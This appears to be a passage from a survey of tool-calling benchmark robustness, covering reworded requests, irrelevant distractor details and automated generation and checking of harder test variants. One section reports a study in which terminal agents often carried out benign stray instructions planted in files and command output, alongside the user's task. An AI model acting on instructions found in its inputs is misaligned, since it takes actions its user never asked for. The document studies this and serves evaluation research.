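A language model judge would probably catch those examples, but it also makes mistakes. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that the judge in LiveMCPBench, another tool-calling benchmark, disagreed with human experts on 29 of 95 tasks. Over 23 complete runs of the same setup, the score ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. Part of that spread comes from the model under test, which also varied from run to run, but 18.9 points is more than any of the nine models lost through rewording.

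Vaghasiya and colleagues propose using fixed checks for everything a program can verify and a judge only for the rest. The judge cannot overturn a failed check. They tried this on 70 tasks with six models, and 401 of the 420 verdicts agreed with the experts'. In the other 19, the grader was too strict. For the restaurant booking, a program would convert the date and time to a standard form before comparing them and would require a party size of exactly two. Only the notes would go to the judge. The Miami problem can be solved without a judge, using a table of American states and their abbreviations.

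Xu and colleagues use a judge for argument values and record the cases where the judge fails as a separate kind of error. These cases still lower the model's score, but a reader can see how many there are.

None of this helps if the expected call is wrong. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes such errors in CONFETTI, including calls that did not fit the conversation. GPT-5 checked all 506 entries and flagged suspicious ones, and a human reviewer accepted, rejected or edited each suggested correction.

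### Hints and formal language

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested email assistants on two benchmarks, using reworded requests. The rewordings leave names and numbers unchanged, so spelling explains little of what they found. ToolTalk's harder part has 50 conversations, and the model must make every required call and take no wrong action for a conversation to succeed. The 90 WorkBench tasks are graded by whether the mailbox and other simulated data end up in the right state.

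GPT-5.4 mini rewrote the requests in different styles, and a rule-based program converted them into four varieties of English. On the original requests, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 52.7 percent of ToolTalk conversations and 90.7 percent of WorkBench tasks. The changes below are in percentage points, with an asterisk where *p* < 0.05.

| Reworded request | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | −22.4* | −10.7* |
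| Formal | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Concise | −9.0* | +4.1 |
| Verbose | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotional | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Ungrammatical | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Nigerian English | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Chen and colleagues did not correct these *p*-values for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the results marked significant may be due to chance. The concise versions were meant as a harmless control, but they lowered scores on ToolTalk by 9 points. The dialect program applied every feature it could, so its dialect is denser than what most people write. The results for indirect and formal requests are more reliable because the effects are large and appear on both benchmarks.

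Indirect requests also lowered the scores of the other two models tested on ToolTalk, by 19.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 14.3 for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.6 Terra lost the most points, but GPT-5.4 mini started with a lower score than Terra and lost a larger share of it, 53 percent compared with Terra's 43 percent.

The models mostly left work undone. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls that GPT-5.6 Terra made fell by about 11 points when the request was indirect and about 10 points when it was formal, with no significant change in wrong actions. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks with no tool call at all from 0.4 to 12.2 percent, an increase almost exactly equal to the drop in accuracy. Indirect wording hardly changed that share, but the model's calls matched the expected ones less well.

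Chen and colleagues suspect that both styles make the request harder to spot. Indirect versions often drop the verb that names the action, and formal ones tend to move it into a subordinate clause. The results fit this explanation, though for some of the indirect versions, as with the remark about dinner at Luigi's, doing nothing yet may also be a defensible response. Only 64 of the 90 WorkBench tasks had an indirect version that passed the checks, which suggests that it is hard to hint at a task without changing it.

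#### TRAJECT-Bench

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, shows a similar effect. It has simple and hard versions of requests that need several independent tool calls, typically three to ten or more. The simple version states what to do and gives the main argument values. The hard version implies them, for example by asking for hotels with a "good record" instead of saying to sort hotels by review score.

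Claude 4 chose exactly the right set of tools for 84.6 percent of the simple requests and 44.5 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5 mini fell from 81.7 to 15.5 percent, and the drops for the ten models ranged from 39 to 66 points. This score compares only the tools' names, so the spelling of argument values cannot affect it. A separate score for argument values fell by 1 to 19 points.

Some of the drop may come from ambiguity. A travel agent asked for hotels with a good record might reasonably filter out the bad ones instead of sorting the list. He and colleagues used a language model and human reviewers to reduce such cases, but a request this indirect barely counts as a rewording.

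Systems with very large toolsets often use a search step to narrow the model's choices, and the effect was worse when this step picked 20 tools. One such search found 90.6 percent of the necessary tools for simple requests and 58.5 percent for hard ones. Claude 4 then chose the right set for only 3.1 percent of the hard requests, since it cannot call a tool that the search missed. An agent that searched again before each step brought this figure back up to 47.2 percent.

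*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using five rewordings of each task from two benchmarks, one of simulated customer service and one of general research tasks. Sensitivity to wording differed widely between models, and the latest ones generally appeared only slightly less sensitive.

### Wording and the decision to call a tool

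A model may also answer from memory when it should have called a tool. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures how much this depends on the wording of the instructions. Six open models were given questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics, each with five wordings of the instructions. The models could call programs that computed the answer or helped to find it.

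Qwen3-8B received five wordings of a question about the number of heavy atoms in a molecule. With four of them, it called the atom-counting tool and answered correctly. With the fifth, which shows the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself, ran out of space and got the answer wrong.

If *c* is the share of questions on which a model calls a tool, *a*₁ its accuracy when it calls and *a*₀ its accuracy when it does not, then

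accuracy = *a*₀ + *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₀).

Suppose a model is right 98 percent of the time with the tool and 50 percent without it. A wording that reduces its call rate from 90 to 50 percent lowers its accuracy by 0.4 × 48, or about 19 percentage points, even though the tool is just as reliable. In the molecule questions, where models that called the tool were almost always right, the gap between the highest and lowest call rates was 43 points for Qwen3-8B and 27 for Phi-4. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the tool's answer in the prompt, all six models scored at least 98 percent on average and wording hardly mattered.

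For some models, a single phrase in the instructions sharply reduced tool calls. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool on at most 3 percent of questions when the instructions were to give only the answer, and on at least 61 percent under every other wording. With that phrase removed, it called tools under all five wordings. The model seems to have treated an instruction about the reply's format as a reason not to use tools. For Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, removing the phrase made little difference.

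The format of the calls also matters. In the main experiment, models wrote calls as lines of plain text. Three models also answered the molecule questions through their built-in tool-calling format, and all three then called a tool every time, whatever the wording. On other tasks, call rates in the built-in format still varied with the wording, from 24 to 84 percent for Qwen3-8B in mathematics and from 28 to 90 percent for Mistral Small on questions about tables.

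These swings can change which model looks better. On the molecule questions, each model in 4 of the 15 possible pairs led the other by more than 5 points under some wording. No pair reversed like this when the models reasoned without tools. The experiment covers open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Its tools needed few argument values, so it tests whether models call a tool more than how well they fill in the arguments.

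### Invalid requests that pass once reworded

Sometimes the correct response is to make no call. If a user asks for one table "on Friday at 7 pm, on Saturday", the model should not book anything until the user clarifies which day they mean. A good rewording keeps the contradiction, and the model should still detect it.

In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026) tested this on a related task. Their models turn a network operator's request into service targets, such as a minimum amount of memory for the machine that will run a program. The output is structured data rather than a tool call, but the model fills in names and values in much the same way. The correct output is an empty list for 195 of the 716 requests, which were ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or impossible to express in the supported measures.

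Claude Sonnet 5.5 rewrote each request in three ways. One version added sentences of background around the request, another rephrased and reordered it, and the third turned it into a hurried list with typing errors and abbreviations. Programs checked that each version kept the numbers, units and names. A human reviewer examined the versions of 100 requests and agreed with 95 percent of them, so the rewording may have removed the defect from a few invalid requests.

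Ahmed and colleagues tested four small models, each with four kinds of prompt. Rejection of invalid requests fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. The largest drop was 18.8 points, for Gemma 4 E4B without examples in the prompt. The grader did not cause these drops, because a rejection is an empty list, which can be written only one way. For valid requests, the score for correct targets fell in 14 combinations, by at most 9.4 points.

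Different kinds of rewording led models to miss different defects. Reordering a request or breaking it into a list separated the two halves of a contradiction, and models accepted more conflicting requests. Adding background sentences made broken fragments read like ordinary prose, and models accepted more malformed requests.

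## Inserting irrelevant details into a request

A model can also mishandle a valid request when the surrounding sentences contain details that appear to belong in the tool call, because it must select which parts of the message to use.

### Four kinds of distractor detail

Each sentence in the table follows "Book a table for two at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm."

| Kind of detail | Added sentence | A mistake it could cause |
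|---|---|---|
| Topical background | Luigi's has been in the same family for decades. | `notes="family-run restaurant"` |
| Rival value | My sister went with five friends last Saturday. | `party_size=6` or `date="Saturday"` |
| Hedged or second-hand information | Someone at work thinks they may have tables outside now. | `seating="outdoor"` |
| Extra harmless instruction | Keep your reply to one sentence. | A one-sentence answer and no call |

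Topical background is about the same subject as the request but contains nothing that could fill a required argument. A rival value has the same type as one the call needs, so the request contains two candidates for, say, the day or the number of people. Hedged information may lead the model to treat a rumour as a preference.

An extra instruction is a distractor only if it has no bearing on the call. If the user adds "and cancel my table on Thursday", and the toolset has a tool for cancelling, the correct answer is now two calls. Even an instruction about the reply can interfere with tool use, as it did when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked Qwen2.5-72B for only the answer. (Unneeded tools and cluttered tool outputs can distract a model too, but they leave the user's message as it was.)

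### How a detail spoils the call

Suppose the user writes, "Book a table for two at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm. My sister went with five friends last Saturday." A model can mishandle this request in three ways.

It may replace a correct value with a rival one:

```
book_table(restaurant="Luigi's", party_size=6, date="Friday", time="7 pm")
```

The number six does not appear in the request, so this model counted the sister and her friends correctly but booked for the wrong group. A party size of 5 would suggest that it copied the nearest number. Either call satisfies the schema, and the restaurant would accept either booking.

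The model may instead fill an optional argument it should have left empty, such as `notes="Sister visited last Saturday"`. The couple still get their table, but a strict grader fails this call just as it fails a booking for the wrong day.

Finally, the model may book the right table and then make an extra call. It might look up the sister's visit, which wastes a little time, or book a second table for six on Saturday, which could cost the user money. A grader that checks only whether the Friday booking exists would pass the model in either case.

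### Irrelevant sentences in school mathematics

Much of the evidence on distraction comes from school mathematics problems, which have a single correct number as their answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school problems. In one problem, Jeanne needs tickets for three fairground rides, and the added sentence gives the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station.

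Templates varied three features of the irrelevant sentence. It could be close to the problem's topic or far from it, such as a remark about somebody's shoe size. It could concern a stranger, or a relative or neighbour of a person in the problem. Its number could be within a factor of ten of the problem's other numbers or very different from them. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences left the answers unchanged. The templates produced 58,052 variants, and the tests used 4,000 of them.

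OpenAI's code-davinci-002, shown one worked example with its reasoning, solved 95 percent of the original problems and 72.4 percent of the variants. It solved every version of only 6 percent of the problems. This last measure is a form of reliable@k with about 40 variants per problem. It is strict because a model that solved 98 percent of variants, with independent errors, would pass only 45 percent of problems.

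Topic had the largest effect on accuracy, which was 63.1 percent when the sentence was close to the problem's topic and 80.7 percent when it was not. Mentioning a familiar person rather than a stranger lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and including a number of similar size lowered it by about 4. This suggests that a detail about the sister's dinner would distract a model more than her shoe size.

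The drop probably overstates the effect of distraction, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, which raises the starting score. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and almost any change to the text could have undone them.

One of their examples shows that a distractor can lead to a wrong answer without leaving a trace in it. A bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The distractor is an added sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompting method, the model used the ten in its calculation and answered $960. With another, it didn't use the ten but left out how long the soap lasts, and answered $96. A study of tool calls that counted only values copied from the distractor would miss the second kind of error.

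Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy on the variants from 72.4 to 77.8 percent and the share of problems solved in every version from 6 to 15 percent. Accuracy on ordinary problems hardly changed. A worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence had a similar effect. A majority vote over 20 answers raised accuracy to 88.1 percent.

#### The kiwi problem

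*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used irrelevant details that were harder to ignore. In one problem from its GSM-NoOp test, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

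Accuracy on GSM-NoOp fell sharply for every model tested, by more than 65 percent for Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues then showed models eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause, but most models did no better. When the eight solutions were to other GSM-NoOp questions, Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found that examples helped. Different kinds of distractors may explain the difference. A model can learn from one example to skip sentences about neighbours, but the small kiwis are among the fruit it has to count.

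Mirzadeh and colleagues took the result as evidence that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Comparing accuracy alone cannot settle this, because a longer problem with an extra number might be harder for other reasons. Qu and Gomes (2026) added controls for these in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. The original GSM-NoOp questions are not public, so they had Claude Opus 4.7 propose new clauses, picked one by hand for each problem template and generated 5,000 questions. They also wrote neutral clauses, with and without the same numbers, and tested an existing set of problems in which the added clause requires one more calculation.

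The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when models reasoned step by step.

| Added clause | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no number | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Neutral, same number as the distractor | −5.2 | −2.1 | −7.6 |
| One more necessary calculation | −3.8 | −4.0 | −9.8 |
| Distractor | −17.1 | −15.6 | −30.3 |

Extra length hardly affected performance, and a stray number lowered it a little. The distractor lowered each model's performance at least three times as much as a clause that lengthened the solution did, so these models were better at using a new fact than at ignoring an irrelevant one.

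Qu and Gomes also examined the activity inside Llama 3.3 and traced the failures to the layers where it selects operations, before it attaches numbers to them. Doubling the output of 134 components in those layers corrected 51 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 19 percent for a similar number of components chosen at random elsewhere. They did not test tool calls. If tool calling works similarly, the closest counterpart to subtracting the small kiwis would be an unnecessary call rather than a wrong party size.

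### Newer models

Models that reason at length before answering resist distraction better. However, *DAGGER* (2026), which uses mathematics problems in Bengali, reports that they still lost 14 to 20 points and needed about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. Quantities belonging to some other person or thing caused the most errors.

Some models ignore a great deal of irrelevant material when the task is formal. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) describes a November test in which open models had to follow a chain of four deductions among irrelevant rules. Most models remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and several, including the fairly small Qwen3.5-9B, made no mistakes with 128. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, fell to 65 percent with 64 irrelevant rules. Neither size nor reasoning training reliably predicted which models would remain stable.

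Customer-service tasks gave much worse results. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distractors to TauBench, where a model deals with a simulated customer and calls tools to look up or change records. The distractor was an unrelated document, an unrelated chat, or a text that a language model had written to resemble the task. These are the scores on the retail tasks for four of the seven models:

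| Model | No distractor | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Text resembling the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 48.7 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 20.0 |

When the added text resembled the task, six of the seven models scored between 20 and 26.3 percent, regardless of their original scores. This narrow range is odd if the models differ in their ability to ignore distractors. The added text may have altered or contradicted many of the same tasks across models, making a different answer reasonable. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped with a task, but that would not catch this problem. On the airline tasks, the same kind of text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8 points.

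### The tool-use tax

In May 2026, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues reported in *Are Tools All We Need?* that three models solved fewer mathematics problems containing distracting details with a calculator than by reasoning alone. They use the term "tool-use tax" for the accuracy lost through the process of calling tools.

GPT-4o-mini wrote four kinds of sentences to put around the original text. In the paper's main example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May.

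| Kind | Example, slightly shortened |
|---|---|
| Thematic background | Clips are commonly sold in bulk at seasonal events. |
| Parallel entity | Marcus sold clips to a different group last summer. |
| Hedged uncertainty | Natalia reportedly sold clips to some friends in April. |
| Semantic paraphrase | In April, Natalia's clip sales reached 48. |

These distractors are milder than they sound. The paraphrases repeat facts that the model needs, so they are hardly distractors. The instructions for the other three kinds banned numbers, so none of them contains a competing number like the sister's party of six. Sentences about a parallel entity also had to contain a word such as "different" or "elsewhere", which signals that they are about something else.

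#### Separating prompt, protocol and result

Zhang and colleagues used 500 math problems from GSM8K and 357 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. For the math problems, the only tool was a calculator. For HotpotQA, the models could also search and read sentences and compare values.

Each model was tested under seven conditions. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems answered correctly, averaged over the original version and the four altered ones.

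| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Prompt in tool-calling style, but no tools | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Tool calls that return nothing useful | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Tool calls with a working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Working calculator, one round of calls | 47.7 | 75.9 | 72.9 |
| Calculator that returns the final answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |
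| Working calculator, distractors removed | 52.5 | 79.7 | 76.0 |

The first four rows divide the difference between reasoning alone and using the calculator into three parts:

total change = effect of prompt style + effect of calling protocol + effect of real results

For Qwen3-4B, that is −0.6 − 54.2 + 21.4 = −33.4 points. For Qwen3-32B, it is −12.8 − 27.6 + 24.8 = −15.6 points, and for GPT-4.1-mini, it is −4.0 − 37.9 + 27.8 = −14.1 points.

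The total is reliable, but the split between protocol and results is less so. A calculator that returns nothing useful may also confuse the model, which would overstate both the loss from the protocol and the gain from real results by the same amount. Adding the two effects together cancels any such error. The combined loss is 32.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini, but only 2.8 for Qwen3-32B, whose total loss came mostly from the change of prompt style.

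Tools reduced accuracy much less on HotpotQA, where reasoning alone was 0.6 to 2.5 points more accurate. Qwen3-4B scored 15.6 points higher with real results than with useless ones. This gain was slightly larger than the 14.2 points lost to the protocol, but the change of prompt style lowered accuracy by another 3.9 points. In one version, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1.7 points higher with tools, a difference of only six questions.

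How much a tool helps depends on whether it does something the model cannot do itself. In mathematics, models got some problems right with real tool results but wrong with useless ones. They also solved 90 to 95 percent of these problems by reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, the figure for GPT-4.1-mini was 56 percent, so its tools more often did something the model could not do alone.

#### How much was due to distraction

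The tool-use tax was larger on the original problems than on the distracting ones. This comparison takes the average of the four altered versions:

| Model | With calculator, original | With calculator, altered | Reasoning alone, original | Reasoning alone, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.2% | 52.3% | 91.0% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6% | 75.3% | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.4% | 76.9% | 93.2% | 90.1% |

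The paired drop was 3 to 7 points without the calculator. With it, one model lost about 2 points and the other two gained slightly. Removing the distractors barely helped two of the three models (last row of the earlier table). The study is therefore good evidence that calling a calculator can lower accuracy, but not that distraction makes the loss worse.

Sentences about a parallel entity lowered scores for reasoning alone the most, by between 4 and 9.6 points. This agrees with the mathematics tests in which facts about other people were especially distracting.

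Zhang and colleagues recovered part of the loss with a small classifier that sometimes made the model call the calculator again before answering. Combined with a prompt to reflect first, the classifier raised Qwen3-4B's score on held-out problems from 50.6 to 74.9 percent, still about 8 points below reasoning alone. A model can skip the tool for arithmetic, but it can't reserve a restaurant table without one.

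### Stray instructions in an agent's files

In *No More, No Less*, also from May 2026, Mavali, Pape and colleagues tested how agents that work by typing commands into a computer's terminal handle extra instructions. They took 89 existing tasks, removed a necessary piece of information from each request and put it in a file or command output that the agent would probably read. They also placed a distractor, which was a harmless instruction unrelated to the user's goal, beside this cue. In one task, the user wants to recover data from a damaged database. The cue explains the damage and gives the number of records, while the distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file.

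The distractors were thus in the agent's working environment, not in the user's request. An agent has less reason to follow an irrelevant line in a file than a sentence from the user, so the results may not apply to altered requests.

Many agents still followed the distractors. GPT-5.5 used the cue successfully in 85 percent of the tasks it could otherwise solve, but ignored only 27 percent of the distractors it saw. Claude Opus 4.7 used the cue in 77 percent of such tasks and ignored 94 percent of the distractors. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored 12 percent. Often the agent finished the user's task and also carried out the stray instruction, like the extra call in the restaurant example. A benchmark that checks only whether the database was restored would not detect the extra action.

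Mavali and colleagues then looked at what makes a distractor effective:

- **Relevance to the task.** They wrote each distractor in three versions: one with no connection to the task, one that mentioned the general kind of work, and one that fitted the particular task. The open model MiniMax-M2.7 ignored 88, 68 and 50 percent of them respectively. Qwen3.6-35B showed the same trend.
- **Place.** Across all ten models, agents carried out 66 percent of the distractors they encountered in command output, 53 percent of those in code comments and 73 percent of those in data files. For images, video and other binary files the figure was 11 percent, probably because the models could not read them reliably. Different tasks used different places, so small differences between these figures mean little.
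- **A useful cue beside it.** The presence of the cue raised execution of the distractor by 9 to 19 points in the two open models tested. An instruction seems to gain credibility from useful information next to it.

If the last effect also holds for requests, a distractor in the same sentence as the needed values should be harder to ignore than one in a separate sentence. This could be tested with a request such as "Book for two on Friday, not like my sister, who took five friends on Saturday."

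### What counts as irrelevant

The philosopher Paul Grice described a rule of ordinary conversation, under which speakers try to be relevant and listeners assume that they are. Someone who hears about the sister's dinner will look for a reason the user mentioned it. So it is sometimes reasonable to use such a detail when interpreting the request.

The expectation may also explain some of the mistakes in mathematics. School problems seldom contain numbers the solver should ignore, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models learned from problems with only the necessary information. According to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), even OpenAI's o3 solved 29 percent of a set of nonsensical problems as though they made sense. Still, the small kiwis count toward Oliver's total, so the correct answer is 190 whatever the solver expected.

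A booking has no such fact to settle the matter, because the correct call is the one that serves the user. Suppose the request is, "One of us uses a wheelchair. Book a table for two at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm." The required arguments stay the same, and the user has not asked the assistant to mention the wheelchair. But many people would put it in the notes, since a needless note does little harm and a table up a flight of stairs would ruin the evening. Others might leave it out because the user may prefer to share personal information directly. The anniversary raised the same difficulty, but a mistake here could do more harm.

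A practical way to check that a detail is irrelevant is to see whether competent people, working independently, make the same tool call with and without it. One group should see the original request and another the variant, each with the tool's schema. Nobody should see both, because a person who compares them can spot the added sentence and may guess that it is a trap.

If nobody in either group adds a note about the sister, her dinner is probably a fair distractor. If most people who read about the wheelchair mention it in the notes, the expected call has changed, so the variant is no longer answer-preserving. When people disagree, the author can accept both calls or drop the item. The groups don't have to be huge, but they can't be tiny, because even if all 20 people make the original call, as many as 14 percent of people could still do otherwise.

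Irrelevant information can also mislead people, and Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which it lowered the accuracy of children and even some adults. Someone who books for six has probably made a careless mistake, whereas someone who mentions the wheelchair has decided that it matters. Asking each person to check the call and explain it would distinguish the mistake from the decision.

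Qu and Gomes selected clauses that they judged to have no effect on the answer. Mavali and colleagues had four people review each of their 89 tasks, and 60 needed at least one revision, most often because of the useful cue. The reviewers judged whether the distractor was irrelevant, but they knew which text it was, so their reviews don't show what a person would have done on meeting it unprepared.

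## Generating harder variants automatically and checking them

Asking groups of people to answer every variant would take too long for a benchmark with thousands of items, so researchers use language models to write the variants. They then use programs, other models and a small human review to find the faulty ones.

### From one item to a checked variant

The same steps work for all three kinds of alteration:

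1. Take a request with its toolset and expected call, and confirm that the expected call is right.
2. Choose one change: an argument constraint, a rewording or a distractor detail. Record whether it should change the answer.
3. Give a language model the request, the schema and the values that the call needs, and have it write the new request.
4. Keep the expected call if the change should preserve the answer. If it adds a constraint, work out the new call from the new request.
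5. Check the new request and its expected call together.
6. Keep the variant if it passes. If it fails, ask for another version a fixed number of times, then discard the item and record why.

Skipping the first step can spoil every variant of an item. Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed 496 tasks from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92. In one customer-service task, a user cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Two flights remain, at $402 and $306, and the model correctly answered $708. The benchmark's official answer is $1,628, which includes reservations the user wanted to cancel. Any reworded version of this task would have the same wrong total as its official answer.

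Generating each test item together with its answer avoids inheriting errors from existing items. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) generated 3,808 records this way, each with a verified sequence of tool calls, but invented requests may differ from what real users ask.

### What the checks should establish

| Check | A fault it would catch in a booking |
|---|---|
| The request states or implies every value that the call needs | The rewording drops the time |
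| The expected call fits the schema | The party size is the word "two" instead of a number |
| The call runs | The booking system has no restaurant of that name |
| No other call is equally correct | "Friday or Saturday" allows two dates |
| The text is plausible | The user gives the party size as the square root of four |
| People who review a sample agree with the expected call | A mistake that the programs missed |

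The schema check is the easiest to automate. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) describes a benchmark of calls to 81 cloud-network tools. Its generator keeps an item only if the required fields are present, the expected arguments fit the schema, and the difficulty label matches the item's actual structure.

Running the call catches other faults if the tool itself works. *ToolMATH* (2026) ran each tool on five valid inputs and dropped any tool with an output that models judged wrong. It then kept a tool for a given question only if at least one model had called it successfully and reached the right answer. This check also shows that the question is solvable, but it may remove sound questions that are too hard for every model used.

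A tool call can run without error and still be wrong. *RePro* (2026) examines VarBench, a method that generates new mathematics problems together with programs meant to solve them. Some programs did not run, others ran but returned the wrong answer, and some problems broke an unstated condition.

### A booking for three that looks like a booking for two

Suppose a model rewords the restaurant request as "Two friends and I want to eat at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm. Can you book us a table?" Rewording is supposed to preserve the answer, so the expected call still has a party size of two, even though the reworded request is for three people.

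The request is for the user and two friends, but the expected call books a table for two, so the grader will fail a model that correctly books for three. A program that searches the request for the original values will miss the error because it will find "two", "Luigi's", "Friday" and "7 pm". The call also fits the schema, the booking system would accept it, and the request sounds natural.

The obvious remedy, showing another model the request and the expected call and asking whether they match, may be unreliable here. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models judging argument values tend to accept a value that they can see in the text and reject one that they would have to work out. The wrong value in this example, two, appears in the text, so a judge might accept it.

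In one experiment, Ma and colleagues had judges assess a value that came from a list in an earlier tool response. The list also contained wrong values. They measured how often each judge scored a correct value above a wrong one, where guessing gives 50 percent. The four judges did so between 92 and almost 100 percent of the time when the correct entry was visible, but only 40 to 49 percent of the time when their input was cut off before the correct entry and a wrong one stayed in view.

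The judges did much better when a separate model first read the full history and wrote down the expected value and its source, without seeing the value under test. Their scores on the cut-off lists then rose to between 98.4 and 99.6 percent. A model that could see the value under test named the wrong value as the expected one up to six times as often.

For the booking, a second model receives only the new request and the schema, and writes the call. It should return a party size of three, which does not match the expected call, so the variant fails. The second model can also be wrong. When Ma and colleagues put an incorrect value into the written reference, judges often followed it. A mismatch is therefore a reason to discard the variant or show it to a person, but it does not establish which call is correct. The largest judge tested had 27 billion parameters, so stronger models may make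 fewer such mistakes.

A similar safeguard works for tasks governed by long written rules. In *MANTRA* (2026), a language model writes a formal description of how the environment behaves and a set of checks on the agent's actions. A logic solver, which tests whether formal statements are consistent, then searches for conflicts between the two. The method produced 285 tasks in six domains. People inspected every task that passed and found none in which the language model had made the same mistake in both the description and the checks.

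### One-pass rewriting and search

A variant can pass every check and still be no harder than the original. One response is to generate many versions and keep the one that is hardest for a model. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, September 2026) compared this kind of search with rewriting each item once.

HARDEN changes the input *x* of a benchmark item and leaves the expected output *y* alone. For each new input *x*′, the model under test gives *T* responses, and the score is its average grade:

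*s*(*x*′) = (1/*T*) × the sum of Grade(response, *y*) over the *T* responses

The search looks for the lowest score, subject to four conditions:

- Correctness: the new input still contains the evidence needed to reach *y*.
- Realism: it could plausibly occur in that profession.
- Validity: the benchmark's own software can still run it.
- The score is above zero, so the model got it right at least once.

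#### How the search works

Before the search begins, Claude Opus 4.8 studies the chosen items and lists eight to eleven ways to make them harder. For financial reports, these include adding table rows that resemble the one needed and writing numbers in mixed formats. Claude also researches real documents on the web and writes a rubric for realism, without access to the benchmark's items. Under this rubric, for instance, a financial case should contain a proper table, usually with at least eight labelled rows.

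The search then runs for four generations on each item. In each generation, Claude writes 11 variants of the current input, applying one method to each. Three model calls vote on whether each variant is correct, and another three on whether it is realistic. A variant that fails either vote is discarded. The model under test answers each remaining variant ten times. The five variants with the lowest scores stay in the pool, and the lowest becomes the starting point for the next generation. If two scores are equal, the search prefers the variant that produced more varied answers. It also gives priority to methods whose earlier variants passed the checks and lowered scores. At the end, the best variant replaces the original only if the model scored lower on it than on the original.

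In one item, the model must decide whether a confidentiality agreement requires the recipient to return or destroy some information when the agreement ends. The correct answer is that the agreement does not mention this. HARDEN added formal opening clauses beginning with "whereas" and addresses for notices, but left the operative clauses unchanged. The largest model answered correctly ten times out of ten before these additions and three times after them.

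#### Results on three professional benchmarks

Kumaran and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model family, with reasoning disabled. They used 200 items from each of three benchmarks. In FinQA, the model does calculations based on financial reports. In PubMedQA, it answers yes, no or maybe based on a medical abstract. In ContractNLI, it decides whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it.

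As a baseline, Claude rewrote each item once after seeing five difficult examples. In a second version, it could also search the web. These rewrites went through the same correctness and realism checks, and the original item replaced any that failed, as in the search for harder variants. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5 size | Original | One pass | One pass with web | HARDEN |
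|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 35B | 71.6 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 49.4 |
| FinQA | 122B | 72.4 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 59.6 |
| FinQA | 397B | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 60.5 |
| PubMedQA | 35B | 76.1 | 80.2 | 81.9 | 50.4 |
| PubMedQA | 122B | 77.7 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 33.5 |
| PubMedQA | 397B | 76.8 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 37.9 |
| ContractNLI | 35B | 70.5 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 53.8 |
| ContractNLI | 122B | 72.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 54.3 |
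| ContractNLI | 397B | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 60.0 |

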